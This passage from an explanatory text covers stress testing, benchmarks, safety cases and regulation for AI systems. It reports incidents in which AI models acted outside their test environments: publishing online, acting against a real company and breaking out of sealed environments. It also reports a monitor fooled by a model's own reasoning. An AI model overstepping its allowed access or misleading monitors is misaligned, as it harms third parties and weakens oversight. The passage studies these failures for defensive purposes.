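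An instruction saying that there is no internet access does not block access. Testers should try to reach outside addresses from inside the environment before each run, and stop the run automatically if a connection appears. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet, monitoring runs live and reviewing logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The earliest incident took place in January and came to light seven months later.

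The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that one outside partner built all four tests. The incidents therefore had a common cause, and testing more models in the same environment multiplied the exposure. Better configuration would not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke out of an environment meant to be sealed. It also does not help when a test requires internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

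### Evidence that the models discounted

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models, in their written reasoning, treated what they found as part of the exercise. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on this reasoning. It now attributes the models' behaviour partly to *biased reasoning*, in which they favour whichever interpretation of the evidence lets them continue the task, and partly to recklessness.

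In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 assessed each piece of evidence from the run by itself. They judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, whereas the model had done so about 1% of the time in its reasoning during the run. The comparison overstates the bias, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only one thing. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% either way. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated alternative.

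Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about what it was allowed to access. In its reasoning, it already treated the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. In restarts, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The original instructions had not specified which systems were in scope, so clearer instructions might have prevented this incident even with the connection open.

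Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no indication of behaviour this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. When the company built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all of those runs, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake. The test therefore can't show how often the newer models would do the same to a real company.

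The assessment is also a developer's account of its own products, and it relies heavily on language models to classify what other models wrote. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

### When a test suite wears out

Goodhart's law applies to tests as well as to rewards, and the third premise often fails without any deliberate cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task comes from a problem reported in a public software project, and a model passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. By February 2026 the best published score had reached 80.9%. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores, for two reasons.

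The first was leakage. The original repairs are public, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included the name of a setting that the hidden tests required but that was missing from the task description.

The second was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws. Many tests rejected correct repairs for differing in some detail from the original. That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier error rate estimate of 5 to 10%, and its page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

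OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An audit assisted by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, leaving 531 sound ones. The best model passed 587 tasks, so at least 56 of those must have been broken. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

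Developers can reduce leakage with *fresh* tests, written after the model's training cutoff, and *withheld* tests, which they keep private. OpenAI now favours tasks written privately by experts. Epoch AI instead keeps the public tasks but blocks network access and deletes each project's later history, so that a model can't look up the fix during the test. This doesn't remove any fix it learned in training.

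A withheld test also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions of a scheduler would each pass 80% of all possible cases, and the developer tries them on 200 private cases. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 85% on average, by luck. The developer should keep a separate set of cases and use it only once, to test the chosen version.

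Fresh tests are easy to obtain for power grids, since every month brings new weather and demand. An operator can also publish the ranges of its scenarios, so developers know what to prepare for, and draw the exact values only on the day of the test. Scores on new tests aren't directly comparable with scores on old ones, but running one unchanged version of the system on both sets shows how much of any difference comes from the tests.

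### Monitoring, and when to test again

Changing any model, tool, data feed or fallback rule can make the fourth premise false. Changes in the world can also make old results out of date, even if the software stays the same.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should therefore continue stress testing during deployment, with controlled exposure to rare events. They support this by claiming that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems. But the theorem they cite shows only that in almost any multi-step setting, somebody could hold a mistaken model of the world that leads to disaster, not that a particular developer holds one. Even without the theorem, heat pumps, new generators and new trading tactics are reason enough to keep testing.

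If a system rarely fails, its failures alone will be slow to reveal that it is getting worse, so an operator should also watch for earlier signs, such as growing forecast errors, shrinking spare capacity at the evening peak or more frequent use of the fallback rule. Suppose that in testing, actual peak demand exceeded the forecast by 100 MW or more on 5% of days. If that rate still holds and days are independent, five or more such days will occur in only 1.6% of 30-day months, so the operator could set an alarm at five. This would still cause a false alarm about once every five years, and more often in practice, because a single heatwave can produce five such days in a row. The operator should therefore investigate an alarm before concluding that the scheduler has deteriorated.

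A monitor should not depend on the system's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In one of the other incidents, though, the monitor caught the problem only because of what the model wrote, so it is probably safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

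Some changes should trigger new tests at once:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| Retraining or a new model version | Everything, with a new search for failures |
| A new tool, data feed, instruction or fallback rule | The whole system, with faults injected at the new connection |
| A wider operational design domain, such as a new region | New scenarios, and the simulator against records from that region |
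| A new market rule or a published exploit | The current version against a newly optimised adversary |
| An alarm, incident or near miss | The conditions that led to it, and variations on them |

An operator that rents a language model from a supplier may not learn of every update. Running the same small set of cases each day and comparing the answers with earlier ones can reveal an unannounced change.

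### A safety case for the scheduler

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so a critic can see which part of the argument depends on which test.

For the small grid, the main claim might be that the grid fails to meet demand in at most 1 hour in 1,000, at temperatures from −10 to 40 degrees and with at most one generator out of service. This first attempt fails because the earlier table shows a shortage in 5.95% of hours, or about 60 in 1,000, when only A and B are running.

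Suppose the operator responds by always starting generator C in advance and paying factories to cut their use by 150 MW on request. Supply now covers all four rows of that table. A reviewer points out that the table omits the loss of generator A. Without A, the other two generators can produce 700 MW and the factories can cut 150 MW, which is not enough even for the normal demand of 950 MW. If A breaks down in 1% of hours, as B does, the failure rate is ten times the limit. The operator must either add another 200 MW of reserve to cover high demand without A or make a weaker claim.

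The argument also has to support the four premises:

| Premise | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests resemble deployment | Live days compared with simulations of the same days | A real shortage that the simulation missed |
| Behaviour is the same in tests | Live days replayed through the test equipment | A schedule that differs from the live one |
| Tests were not a target | A final set of recent days, used once | Signs that developers had tuned the scheduler on them |
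| Nothing has changed | A record of every component's version | A version that differs from the tested one |

The last column matters because people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case was full of errors. Those responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork.

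Outside review is one defence. METR (2026) examined an Anthropic report arguing that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, and the original review concluded that the report did not adequately support this. In a separate review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

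### What standards and the law ask for

UL 4600 is one of three vehicle standards that deal with much of this subject. First published in the United States in 2020, it covers self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It lists topics the case must address but sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. It also requires indicators, measured during operation, that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

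ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing has broken, for example because a camera performs poorly in low sun or a driver misuses a feature. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken components.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both ISO standards to AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, check that the training and test data are adequate for those requirements, argue from evidence that the component meets them, and keep monitoring it after release. None of the three standards is meant for power grids, but a grid operator could use their structure.

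Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become future inputs. Developers also have to guard against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so developers still have to justify the level they consider appropriate.

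High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, so a scheduler that only minimises cost may fall outside the definition. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices.

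The Act also requires companies that supply high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and to repeat the formal assessment after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. A supplier that describes its regular retraining in the original assessment may therefore not need a new assessment each time it retrains, but it would still need to run its stress tests on each retrained copy.
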